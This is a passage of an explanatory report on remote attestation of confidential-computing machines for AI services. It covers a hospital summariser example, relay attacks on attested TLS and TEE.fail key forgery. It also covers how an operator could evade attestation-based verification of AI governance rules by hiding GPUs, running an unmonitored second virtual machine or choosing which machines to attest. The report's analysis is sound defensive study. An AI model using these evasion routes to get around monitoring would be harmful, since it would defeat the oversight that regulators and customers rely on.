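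That draft's designers argue that their binding prevents replay, the reuse of old evidence, because it includes randomness from both sides. Sardar and colleagues object that the binding contains no shared secret and so does not prevent relay, the use of new evidence from the wrong machine. Both claims can be true. On 20 September, the designers published a later version than the one Sardar and colleagues criticise.

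Van Lare, whose company Anjuna sells confidential-computing software, stresses that the flaw is in one way of composing protocols, not in the hardware or attestation itself. He recommends attesting each machine first, giving it a shared secret if it passes, and building the connection from that secret. This would keep evidence out of the handshake, but the first delivery of the secret leaves the same problem of establishing who receives it. An impostor running identical software on a genuine processor of an accepted type could also pass attestation, because the measurements would be the same, although Van Lare says it could not.

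### Location and custody

Software has the same measurement whether it runs in a guarded data centre or a garage. The chip's certificate names its maker but not its current owner. Usama and Peg (2026) note that attested TLS without an ordinary certificate doesn't authenticate the server's identity, and that the machine doesn't measure its hostname. An attacker can therefore divert a connection to another data centre. If the hospital's contract requires letters to stay in the country, a passing result is not evidence that they do.

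Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a way to show which organisation manages a machine. It uses the unique identifier that current processors from Intel and AMD already have:

1. The organisation reads the chip's identifier from evidence or a certificate that the chip maker has signed.
2. It signs its own certificate for that identifier and publishes it.
3. The hospital verifies the machine's attestation evidence as usual.
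4. It then checks that the identifier in the evidence matches the one in the organisation's certificate, and that the organisation has not revoked it.

An attacker who obtains a copy of the organisation's certificate cannot use it with a different machine, because the identifiers would not match. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. Sakurai, who works for the confidential-computing company Acompany, compares the design with earlier proposals:

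| Proposal | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | AMD, which certifies a key for a particular cloud company | AMD only, and intended for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a TPM | Adds 300 to 550 milliseconds and relies on the TPM's security |
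| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Tested for Arm processors only in emulation |

Such a certificate shows that an organisation once registered the chip and has not withdrawn its endorsement. This is weaker than Sakurai's claim that a verifier can use it to confirm that a machine is in a secure environment. If thieves took the server, the certificate would remain valid until somebody revoked it. The design's threat model also excludes attackers who reach the organisation's own machines through poor management or a compromised supply chain.

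None of these proposals measures a machine's location. The organisation can assert that a chip is in Frankfurt, but the hospital has to trust the organisation's records and guards. The hospital also needs a reliable source for the certificates, which Sakurai leaves out of scope. Participants in the IETF discussions have asked how a relying party should learn which chip identifiers are legitimate.

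### The maker's key and firmware

Every check so far assumes that only a genuine machine could have signed the evidence. Sakurai notes that the maker knows either the chip's signing key or the secret used to derive it. The maker, or a thief who copied the key or secret, could therefore sign evidence for an environment that doesn't exist. Customers also rely on the maker's firmware, which they often can't rebuild from source.

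Hardware faults can weaken keys without exposing the maker's secrets. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which sometimes returned insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. A program in a TEE might use such numbers to create its encryption key. The evidence would still correctly include the key's public half, even if an attacker could predict the key. The researchers do not claim that this has broken any particular product.

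Unmitigated Risk describes a record of vulnerabilities that grows every year and a hardware root of trust with "a demonstrated shelf life", though the essay still supports the technology. Firmware updates can repair some flaws, but flaws in the hardware itself may remain until customers buy new processors.

TEE.fail, which researchers disclosed in October 2025, is a hardware flaw of this kind. Exploiting it requires physical access to the machine and equipment that its discoverers say costs under $1,000. On Intel systems, the attacker can obtain the signing key and forge attestation reports. Sakurai explains that a fix would require changing the processor's memory encryption, and considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for one.

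Better nonces and connection binding do not help against a forged report, because the attacker can insert the values the hospital expects. A forged processor report can also undermine the GPU evidence that depends on it. Sakurai's check would still expose a report forged with a key from the attacker's own machine, because the maker's certificate ties that key to the wrong chip.

Sardar and colleagues compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The flaw they found in Cocos AI scores 7.5, while Fabricked, a 2026 vulnerability, scores 5.9, and TEE.fail has no catalogue entry and so no score. This ranking is misleading because a missing score doesn't make an attack harmless. Exploiting the Cocos AI flaw also requires a private key, which an attacker could get through an attack like TEE.fail.

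### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from their threat models, the lists of attacks their products are meant to stop. This is reasonable for a machine in a guarded building, but many customers buy TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator, whose staff can usually reach the machine.

Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica article, reports the critics' reply that anyone who expected TEEs to keep computing private in an untrusted data centre should reconsider after these attacks. The article also compares the exclusion with what companies tell the public. In a post about possibly using TEEs for chat sessions, Anthropic wrote that the enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". Microsoft's marketing discussed the protections without mentioning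 the exclusion. Cloudflare claimed more specifically that memory encryption protects data if somebody steals a server.

The makers and the critics largely agree about what the hardware can do but disagree about whether customers understand it. A hospital that reads only "protected from the operator" would probably not guess that the protection covers attacks by an administrator at a keyboard but not by a technician who opens the server.

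### When the hospital trusts the holder, and when it doesn't

Suppose the AI provider rents its machines from a large cloud company. The hospital trusts the cloud company to guard the data centre but doesn't want the provider's engineers to read the letters. Attestation suits this case well because the engineers can't walk in, so they would need a flaw in the software, firmware or protocol to see the letters. The hospital can require a new nonce, evidence tied to its own connection, recent firmware, and a certificate from the cloud company for the chip. It still depends on the cloud company's staff and procurement, but its letters are much better protected from remote intruders and careless administrators than they would be on an ordinary server.

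If the provider owns the machines and the hospital suspects the provider itself, a custody certificate adds nothing, because the provider signs it. The provider has physical access to the machines and as much time as it wants. It also decides which machine handles each customer's work. In *Move fast, make shit*, deeglaze observes that a cloud company needs to extract the secrets of only one machine, since it can send its target there. If the provider had 5,000 servers and had compromised one, a random check of 50 would find that server only 1 per cent of the time, even if the check could recognise it.

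A passing result is still some evidence in this second case, because an attack on the hardware takes skill, equipment and access to the server room. Without a TEE, one dishonest engineer could copy the letters with a few commands. But the result can't rule out an attack by a determined provider, so the hospital would do better to ask that someone it trusts hold the machines. Discussing networks that anyone may join, a participant in the forum thread *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications* similarly argues that physical attacks matter less if banks or other trusted providers run the machines, but that users then have to trust those providers fully again.

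## What happens outside the attested machine

Even when someone trustworthy holds the machines, attestation covers only the machine that processes the hospital's letters. That is usually enough for the hospital, because its software encrypts each letter for a machine that has just passed attestation. But a regulator who wants to confirm that a company runs no banned model, or that it filters every request for misuse, has to know about all the company's machines.

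Attestation can support the claim that a particular program ran on a particular machine. Each signed report describes only one machine, so valid reports alone, however many there are, can't establish that nothing else ran anywhere. They also can't establish that the operator handles every request this way, since that would mean no request took another route.

### Sixty results from a hundred machines

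Suppose an operator declares 100 machines of the same size and shows a regulator valid results for 60. The regulator first has to check that the results come from 60 different machines, because one physical machine can run several protected virtual machines, each with its own report. Comparing the chips' identifiers would reveal duplicates. The regulator should also send all the nonces at once and without warning. Otherwise the operator could load the approved software on a machine just long enough to answer, then return it to other work.

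If the results pass these checks and the four premises hold, the approved software was running on 60 machines at that moment, but other software may have been running on them too. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) points out that the hypervisor could start a second protected virtual machine beside the attested one, with a different model and no monitoring. The isolation that keeps the operator out of the attested virtual machine also prevents that machine from detecting the second one.

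The regulator learns nothing about the other 40 machines. They could be switched off, awaiting repair, too old to support attestation, or training a banned model. Together they have two-thirds as much capacity as the 60 that returned results. Undeclared machines leave a bigger gap, since the regulator would receive the same 60 results if the operator had another 200 machines in a different building.

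The 60 aren't a fair sample either, because the operator picked them. If five machines were running a banned program, the operator would simply leave those out. If the regulator had drawn 60 of the 100 at random, the chance of missing all five would be under 1 per cent:

`(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = 0.9%`

With only one such machine, the chance of missing it would be 40 per cent. A random draw also covers only the machines on the operator's list.

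### What a claim of absence needs

To conclude that the operator runs no banned program, the regulator needs several things besides attestation results:

- A complete inventory. A few companies make most advanced AI chips, so the regulator could start from their sales records instead of the operator's list, but it would also have to trace chips that buyers resell.
- Control of network traffic. If everything that enters or leaves the building passes through a monitored gateway, an undeclared machine inside can't easily serve customers. It could still train a model on data that is already there.
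- A rule that data or keys go only to attested machines.
- Inspection. Somebody has to compare the machines in the building with the inventory, look for cables that bypass the gateway, and check whether the electricity bill fits the declared work.

A claim about every request also depends on how customers connect. If every customer's software refused unattested machines, as the hospital's does, the operator couldn't divert requests to them. The regulator would still have to find out whether any customers connect another way.

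### A guarantee that follows the key

Attestation can directly enforce only one item on this list, the rule about keys. The owner of a file encrypts it and leaves the key with a key broker, a service that releases keys only to machines whose evidence it has checked. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation support in Amazon KMS* describes one such service, which encrypts the requested secret with the attested machine's public key, as the hospital does with its letters.

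The owner can therefore claim that no other machine can read the file, as long as the key exists only in the broker and in machines that passed. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* applies the idea to a developer that licenses a model to customers but wants to keep the weights secret from them, like the device manufacturer in Birkholz and colleagues' example. The key goes only to the program the developer has approved.

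The broker's rule can only distinguish between things that the attestation measures separately. In Confidential AI's system, the attestation report covers a whole node, including the software that starts containers (packaged programs), but not the containers themselves, because nobody knows at start-up which ones will run. Two containers on the same node therefore have the same attestation. If the broker had relied on the start-up measurement alone, any container on an approved node could have fetched another's key. The company had to add a separate identity for each workload, and it couldn't take that identity from the system that manages the containers, because its design treats that system as hostile.

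It also matters who checks the evidence before the broker releases a key. Google Cloud used to be the obvious verifier for its own Confidential Space service. According to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), customers can now have Intel's verification service do the check instead, so that the company renting out the machines doesn't also vouch for them.

Suppose the 60 machines in the example received the key to a model's weights and the other 40 didn't. If no readable copy of the weights exists elsewhere, the 40 can't run that model, but they can run any other, including one the operator downloaded or trained in secret. Ruling out other copies is hard because the developer probably had the weights in readable form during training, and one forgotten backup would break the guarantee. If the broker later withdraws its approval of a program, machines that already have the key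 can keep using it until they shut down.

### Verifying limits on AI

Governance researchers want to use attestation to verify agreements that restrict the training or use of powerful AI models. Gloria Z argues for this at length in an essay from MIRI's Technical Governance Fellowship. The essay does not necessarily reflect the views of MIRI, which has proposed a treaty to limit AI training.

Gloria Z argues that countries have strong reasons to break such an agreement secretly, so nobody will accept one without verification. The obvious way to verify how people use AI is to read their conversations, which Gloria Z considers one of the worst possible outcomes. TEEs let an auditor check how the data is processed instead of reading it. The rules might require every request to pass through access controls, a safety filter and a log of computing resources. The auditor would review that software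 once, then use attestation to confirm that it is running, without seeing any prompts.

Protected virtual machines are also practical because they run ordinary software, whereas cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an answer slow the model down by several orders of magnitude. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use TEEs in products, and their customers' software performs nearly the same check that an auditor would. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to solve many of the problems that those governing AI would otherwise have to pay to solve.

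OpenAI is building monitoring that resembles this proposal. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for misuse across a customer's related requests. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer controls either the storage or the encryption keys. The description doesn't mention attestation, so a customer would need other evidence of which program reads the content.

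Gloria Z divides verification into three tasks. Companies would declare their workloads, and an auditor would have to establish that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that nothing is missing. Attestation could do much of the work on accuracy and rules. Completeness is a claim of absence, and a small gap can matter a great deal. The essay imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, that hides 1 per cent of its capacity:

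`100 GPUs × 10^15 operations per second = 10^17 operations per second`

`10^24 operations / 10^17 per second = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days`

MIRI's proposed treaty sets its "strict threshold" at 10^24 operations. Gloria Z rounds the time to 100 days and calls the estimate very rough. If the hidden GPUs reached only 40 per cent of their top speed, they would need about 290 days, which could still fall between annual inspections.

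The essay suggests several ways to look for hidden work. Training a model leaves different patterns in power use and network traffic than answering requests does. An auditor can rerun randomly chosen workloads to catch a company that overstates how much computing they needed. The auditor can also have a GPU run a quick calculation with weights it supposedly holds in memory. If random checks confirm that a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory holds 75 gigabytes of approved weights, little room remains for a second model. Detailed measurements can undermine privacy, though, and researchers have shown that a processor's activity counters can reveal secrets from inside a TEE.

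### Why the essay puts hardware first

Gloria Z nevertheless considers auditing the hardware the biggest problem. Every other check relies on the chip to report its state correctly, and outsiders can't inspect a chip's design and manufacture the way they can inspect and rebuild published software. If the maker let an auditor into the factory, everyone else would have to trust the auditor. Gloria Z finds the signing keys even harder to accept, because whoever holds or certifies them can forge reports.

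A hospital might reasonably assume that a chip maker won't forge evidence to read patient letters. That assumption is less safe under a treaty, because the suspect may be a government that can influence the chip maker and has its own access to the data centre. Other governments are unlikely to rely only on chip makers based in that country.

Commercial services already face a milder form of the problem. Cohere, for example, acknowledges that its customers can't audit some closed-source firmware from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform. Gloria Z sees hope in open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, since some open designs are already in commercial products.

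The ranking makes sense for claims of presence, which are worthless if the chip's reports are false. It is less convincing for limits on AI. A perfectly auditable chip in one machine would not reveal a warehouse full of others. The essay itself lists the completeness of declarations among the problems with no settled solution, whereas it describes open chip designs as mainly needing money and effort. Auditable chips would still help with part of the completeness problem. A chip that reported everything it ran, including the second virtual machine, would close the gap within declared machines, and an auditor would need good reason to believe that report.

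### How ready is attestation?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) classifies twenty ways to govern AI models while they are in use. It rates attested inference, in which a model answers requests inside a TEE, as "near-term", meaning that the technology exists but providers still need roughly two to three years to integrate it or scale it up. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms get the better rating of "currently deployable", which requires only that the underlying technology is in commercial use.

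Ansari also considers twelve combinations of an adversary's role and capability. Attestation is adequate in two, partly effective in six, inadequate in one and irrelevant in three. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a company that runs models with a state's resources, the most important adversary for a treaty. Power monitoring for individual requests could help expose hidden work, but it is further from use than attestation. The taxonomy puts it in the lowest category, "speculative". Data centres have power meters, but providers don't offer customers readings for individual requests.

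Ansari attributes the delay to providers' product decisions rather than missing technology. This seems right, since *OpenPcc* (2026) presents a working open-source prototype that combines attestation of an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 with a public software log. The taxonomy's statements about individual providers are based on documents saved on 22 May 2026 and need some correction.

It says that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document confidential inference. But Anthropic had already published a research paper on the subject, announced in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the paper, says it sets out design principles and security considerations, so it documents a design rather than a service that customers can check.

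OpenAI has since changed its position. It introduced a feature called Private Inference in September and began testing it with a small group of business customers in November, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*. OpenAI says the feature processes prompts in "attested confidential environments". It has not disclosed how the feature works technically, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, so outsiders can't yet tell what a customer could verify.

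AWS already lets customers attest machines they rent, including ones with GPUs and AI chips (AWS, 2025). The taxonomy, however, describes Amazon's offering as TEEs for ordinary processors, with no attested inference through Bedrock, its service for hosted models. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* also says that signed measurements back the parts of Bedrock's newer engine that handle weights and prompts. These measurements may help Amazon enforce its own rules, but a customer who doesn't receive them still has to trust Amazon.

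The entry on Google is better supported. Lugani and Narjala describe attested machines and encryption tools for customers who run their own models. They don't announce an attested version of Google's hosted Gemini service.

Ansari's main finding still holds after these corrections, because none of the four providers is known to give ordinary customers attestation evidence for a hosted model. The rating is slightly pessimistic for the industry as a whole, since Cohere already provides such evidence. If all four did the same, customers would have better evidence about the machines they connect to, but a regulator would learn nothing more about machines that nobody connects to, or about people who run downloadable models on their own computers.

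### Staff, updates and the people who read the output

Even if every machine were attested, the evidence would not cover some parts of a deployed system. In the hospital's case, somebody at the provider decides which release goes on the approved list. Attestation can show that the machines run release 4.3, but not whether an engineer tested it for a month or rushed the approval to meet a deadline. Gloria Z expects an attacker to look first for this kind of carelessness, such as neglected updates, ignored key revocations, and signature checks replaced with code that checks nothing.

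Outside pressure can also lead a provider to change the software. In the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. A service that stores nothing would have no chats to hand over, but a court or government might order the provider to release a version that stores them. The machines would then correctly report the new version's measurement, and the hospital would be protected only if it noticed that the measurement had changed and refused it.

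Handling incidents also depends on people. Suppose the provider learns about the crash-report fault in release 4.2, and its lawyers take two weeks to agree on a notice to customers. The machines keep passing attestation throughout, and the hospital keeps sending letters. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists incidents, software updates and users' appeals among the open challenges for private AI services. OpenAI also has a legal duty to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for manual review even when a customer has a zero-retention agreement.

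Only people can examine most of this. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for working on site, talking with employees and resolving disputes. An assessor with that kind of access could ask an engineer what the 40 unattested machines are for. The answer might be false, but the assessor could compare it with what other employees say and with the purchase records.

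The hospital's own staff affect the outcome just as much. Suppose the summariser leaves out an allergy in 100 of the 20,000 letters it handles a year. Doctors can catch nearly all of these omissions if they compare every summary with the original letter, but they will probably miss about 50 if they compare only half. A doctor who sees the word "verified" next to the service's name may check fewer summaries, even though the verification had nothing to do with allergies.

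## How attestation is mistaken for certification

The word "attested" can mislead readers as easily as "verified". It has several established meanings, and some imply that a qualified person has examined the product. A supplier who tells the hospital that its service is attested might mean that a chip has signed a hash, that an accountant has tested the company's controls, or only that a build server has recorded how it compiled the program.

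### The senses of the word

Testing laboratories and certifiers take their vocabulary from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. The ISO/IEC standard *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines attestation as issuing a statement, after an examination and a decision, that a product or service meets specified requirements. The statement is called a declaration if the provider issues it, even if a consultant under the provider's control did the examining. It is called certification if an independent body with no interest in using the product issues it. The hospital has such an interest, and the standard has no special term for a customer's statement.

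In RFC 9334, the attester is the machine under examination, whereas in ISO/IEC's sense it is whoever attests to something else after examining it. The verifier's result is closer to ISO/IEC's meaning. An appraisal policy consists of requirements in ISO/IEC's sense, which can be any stated needs or expectations, however detailed, so a pass could count as a statement that the machine meets the policy. To certify that the service keeps no copies of letters, someone would have to make that the requirement and examine the service against it.

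ISO/IEC also distinguishes verification, which can confirm a claim about something that has already happened, from validation, which concerns an intended future use. A passing attestation result is evidence about software that a machine has already loaded. Deciding whether the summariser is suitable for patient letters requires validation.

Accountants use "attestation" for reports on a company's controls, such as its rules on who may approve a release. For online services the usual report is SOC 2, which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a witness's written statement on the US Department of Labor's website, lists the contents of a "type 2" report. Management describes the system and asserts in writing that its controls were well designed and worked throughout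 a stated period. An accountant then tests the controls and gives an opinion on those assertions. arc42's *SOC 2* notes that this produces a report, not a certificate, so a company that calls itself "SOC 2 certified" is using the wrong word.

Management can also leave its suppliers' controls out of a SOC 2 report. If the AI provider rents its machines from a cloud company, the provider's report may omit the guards and technicians at the data centre. Attestation doesn't cover those people either, so the hospital would need the cloud company's own report.

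Software developers use "attestation" in a fourth sense, for a build platform's signed record of which source code, command and components went into a binary. SLSA is an industry specification for such records, and its *Software attestations* says they are "not to be confused with a remote attestation". The signature shows only who made the record. But the record can support the premise of reference, because it links the binary's hash to the source code that reviewers read, which helps when a build isn't reproducible. SLSA doesn't cover code quality or producers who deliberately write malicious software. The build platform can also be compromised, as in the SolarWinds attack, where intruders took it over and inserted malicious code during each build.

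| Sense | Who states what | Examination behind it | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | A machine reports its measurements, and a verifier reports whether they satisfy a policy | A comparison of values | The provider, chip maker or verifier, as far as their contracts provide |
| Declaration | The provider states that its product meets certain requirements | The provider's own | The provider |
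| Certification | An independent body states the same | Testing, inspection or audit against the requirements | The body, which can suspend or withdraw its statement |
| SOC 2 report, type 2 | Management makes assertions about its controls, and an accountant gives an opinion | Tests of the controls over a past period | Management for the assertions and controls, the accountant for the opinion |
| Signed build record | A build platform states how it made a file | None of the code's quality | The platform's operator |

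ISO/IEC notes that even a certificate's assurance is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee, so the hospital needs a suitable contract whichever kind of attestation it receives.

### Claims that go further than the evidence

*AI Attestation*, published by the confidential-computing software vendor Fortanix, answers "Short answer: Yes" to the question of whether attestation can prove which model is serving a request. It explains that the workload measurement includes the model's program, weights and configuration. The answer is fair for a service packaged this way, provided that the customer knows which hash belongs to the model in the contract. It isn't true of attestation in general, because if the measurement leaves out the weights file, attestation doesn't show which weights the service is using.

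On the same page, Fortanix claims that no one can realistically falsify attestation data, because a key in silicon "can't be extracted or replicated without physically destroying the chip". TEE.fail is a counterexample, since it extracted signing keys from working Intel systems. This undermines the premise of genuineness. The evidence supports the weaker claim that forging a report requires a stolen key, which is hard to get without physical access to the machine. Fortanix also relies on the nonce to stop one machine from presenting another's report, but a nonce doesn't prevent relay attacks. The company rightly warns that a valid check against wrong reference values creates "false assurance".

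The Secret Network Foundation (2026) announced in May that its protected virtual machines now supply tokens signed by Intel. It wrote that, for frameworks such as SOC 2, an auditor can validate the token "without taking the platform's word for anything". By default, however, SCRT Labs, the company behind the platform, supplies the appraisal policy. An auditor who accepts the default token learns that Intel found the machine in compliance with that policy, but still relies on the company to decide which measurements are acceptable. The token also provides no evidence of what the approved software does. Operators can add their own policies under separate Intel accounts, so an auditor and a customer could each insist on a list of acceptable measurements they had checked.

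"Correct" is an especially ambiguous word in such claims. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes TEEs, told the British government that attestation provides "cryptographic assurance of the correctness of TCB components", where TCB means the trusted computing base. The consortium's *Securing the Agentic Future* similarly refers to "the correct, unmodified agent code". An engineer may use "correct" to mean the expected version, but an official could easily take it to mean free of faults. The evidence supports only the engineer's meaning. The official's meaning depends on the property premise, which failed for Apple's PCC releases even though every release matched its logged measurement.

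The consortium adds that governance assurances are no substitute for cryptographic guarantees. That is right for establishing which code a machine is running, but cryptography can't establish whether the code is safe, which requires examining the code itself.

According to the Trusted Computing Group, customers now expect continuous proof that machines are "genuine and behaving correctly". It says that providing this through attestation requires an identity endorsed by the vendor, signed claims, and a verifier that checks the claims against a policy. These three things can establish that a chip is genuine and has loaded an approved version. To know that the machine behaves correctly, the customer also needs a review of that version and some assurance that nothing unmeasured has changed it since. The group is more careful later in the article, where it concedes that an unexplained hash is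 no help if a government forces a cloud company to deploy compromised software.

Attestix, which makes software for signing credentials, has moved furthest from the technical meaning of attestation. In a preview copy of its website, the company promises "Cryptographic proof your AI agents are compliant". Its sample credential, labelled as illustrative, is a declaration of conformity with an ordinary digital signature and a placeholder for the auditor. Evidence that the agent complies has to come from the examination behind the declaration, and separate evidence is needed to show that the examined agent is the one running. Jin and colleagues similarly warn against advertising a guardrail proof as a proof of safety.

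Some accounts get the limits right. Cohere tells customers that attestation proves which code is running, "but that code still has to be trustworthy", because anything inside the TEE can see their data. It points them to open, reproducibly built source code that they or someone they choose can inspect. Cohere's page is slightly inaccurate, though, in saying that the result reflects the machine's "current state", since many of the measurements date from start-up. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which studies services that relay requests to language models, says that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". For records of what agents do, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) finds that attestation shifts trust rather than removing the need for it, because customers must now trust the chip maker's endorsements and the verifier's independence.

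### The EU AI Act

Vendors also offer attestation as evidence of compliance with the EU's AI Act, which imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems such as software for recruitment or credit assessment. Before the EU changed the timetable, the small vendor VoltageGPU predicted in *EU AI Act August 2 2026 Deadline* that auditors would soon demand "cryptographic, hardware-level proof" that a system met Article 15 of the Act.

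The EU has since postponed these duties. According to the law firm CMS, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules. National Law Review lists medical devices among those products. The hospital's summariser would get the later date if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, but a program that only shortens letters might not be high-risk at all. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to countries' delays in setting up conformity assessment.

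VoltageGPU's prediction was too broad in any case. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but doesn't mention attestation. It also requires providers to declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use. *Article 15* from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, lists documented error rates and robustness test reports among the ways to demonstrate compliance.

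For any requirement about how the software works, attestation can show that the version in use is the one that was assessed. The ratings in the next table cover only what attestation can contribute beyond this general benefit.

| Requirement | Evidence | What attestation can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | None | Nothing about the analysis of risks | Whether the provider found the serious risks and dealt with them |
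| Data governance | Partial | Which file a measured program trained on, and counts based on its labels | Where the data came from, and whether it represents the patients |
| Logging | Partial | Which program kept the log | Whether the log is complete and its entries are true |
| Human oversight | None | Nothing about the people | Whether doctors understand the output and correct it |
| Accuracy | Partial | That a particular model got a particular test score | Whether the test resembles the real letters |
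| Robustness | Partial | The score on a test with damaged or unusual letters | Failures that the test didn't include |
| Cybersecurity | Direct for one part | That a genuine TEE loaded the approved software | Poisoned training data, deceptive inputs and flaws in the approved code |

Cybersecurity gets the best rating because Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system, and a changed measurement can reveal such an alteration directly. But the article also covers inputs designed to make a model err. If someone words a letter so that the model overlooks an allergy, the approved software processes it like any other letter and the measurement stays the same.

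For logging, Fortanix's *EU AI Act* proposes using the signed record created by each attestation. This record lists the hardware, the software, the policies and the keys released. The hospital could show from these records which version ran on a certain day, but it would need a separate log of what the summariser did with each letter. For human oversight, a measured program can refuse to file a summary until a doctor clicks "approve", but it can't establish that she read the summary.

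*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) describes programs that would automatically check whether AI systems comply with the law. These programs would need reliable information about every component of a system, including models that the provider accesses through another company's service. The paper lists remote attestation of the aspects relevant to compliance as an open problem.

### What attestation adds to an audit

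Despite these limits, attestation can provide more current evidence than a yearly audit. If a SOC 2 report covers 2026 and the next one appears in February 2028, then at the end of January 2028 the hospital is relying on evidence that is at least 13 months old. With attestation, its software can check the provider's machine before each connection and refuse to send a letter if the measurement doesn't match the expected value.

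Auditors also work from samples. Suppose a provider made 250 changes to its software in a year and skipped the required approval for five of them. If the auditor examines 25 changes chosen at random, the chance of missing all five is:

`(225 × 224 × 223 × 222 × 221) / (250 × 249 × 248 × 247 × 246) = 59%`

The hospital's software would refuse all five builds on the first attempt to connect, as long as the changes affected the measurement and nobody had added the new hashes to the list. No auditor would need to be on site, and the provider couldn't tidy up before the check. Every customer can run the same check at almost no extra cost. For the narrow question of which version is running, this is much better evidence than a yearly visit.

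However, repeating the check only answers the same question again. It would never reveal the crash-report fault in release 4.2, which an auditor could find by reading the code or causing a crash. The auditor could also ask who receives the reports and when they are deleted.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed checking audit results while a model is in use as an unsolved problem, partly because running everything in TEEs was too slow for all but a few critical systems. The design by Schnabl and colleagues is one answer, and newer GPUs have removed much of the delay. The remaining problem is mostly organisational, because somebody has to examine a version of the model and tell customers exactly which version they examined.

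### Auditing a version and attesting it

An audit and attestation work best together when the auditor's report names the same hash that the machine measures. For the hospital, the procedure could look like this:

1. An independent reviewer examines release 4.2, including its settings and the way it handles letters, and tests the model on letters like the hospital's.
2. The reviewer rebuilds the software or checks a signed build record, and publishes a report with the hashes of the program, settings and weights.
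3. The hospital puts those hashes on its list of reference values, with a date for the next review.
4. Its software compares them with the provider's evidence at every connection.
5. If the provider installs release 4.3, the check fails until the reviewer has examined the changes.
6. If someone finds a serious fault in release 4.2, the reviewer withdraws the finding and the hospital removes the hashes.

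The reviewer supplies evidence for the premises of property, reference and coverage. Attestation then shows that the machine in use is running the version the reviewer examined, so the finding applies to it. Without it, the hospital would have a careful report on a version the provider might have replaced the next day. ISO/IEC uses "surveillance" to mean repeated assessments that keep a statement of conformity valid. Attestation could serve as continuous surveillance of one condition, that the version hasn't changed.

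This arrangement is slower than most providers would like. If they publish a release every month and a review takes two weeks, they have to keep the old version running during the review. An urgent security patch is harder to handle, because the hospital must either accept unreviewed code or keep using software with a known flaw. The hospital could agree in advance to accept a patch for, say, 14 days if the reviewer has at least read the changed lines.

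A SOC 2 report doesn't replace the review in step 1. The accountant examines the company's controls and doesn't ordinarily establish whether release 4.2 keeps a copy of a letter. A provider can have a clean SOC 2 report and a passing attestation result without anyone having checked this, the one property the hospital cares about. The SOC 2 report is still useful for things outside the measurement, such as who can approve a release and how the company handles incidents.

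### A statement for the hospital

If the provider's dashboard reads "independently verified", a doctor can't tell who verified what. The hospital could give its staff a short statement instead. This one assumes that the review has taken place and that every check has passed:

> On 20 March at 09:01, our software checked the machine that receives our letters. The machine had started on 1 March with release 4.2 of the summariser and the settings and model named in the reviewer's report. Debugging was off, and the firmware met our minimum version. This result depends on the chip maker, and on the data centre's staff to keep attackers away from the hardware. We also rely on the reviewer's findings that the listed hashes belong to release 4.2, that they cover everything that affects how it handles letters, and that this release keeps no copy of a letter after returning the summary. Our check did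 not test those findings. The result does not show that a summary is accurate or that our use of the service is lawful. It does not cover copies in our own mail, backups and patient records, or any other machine the provider runs. Doctors must compare every summary with the original letter before relying on it.
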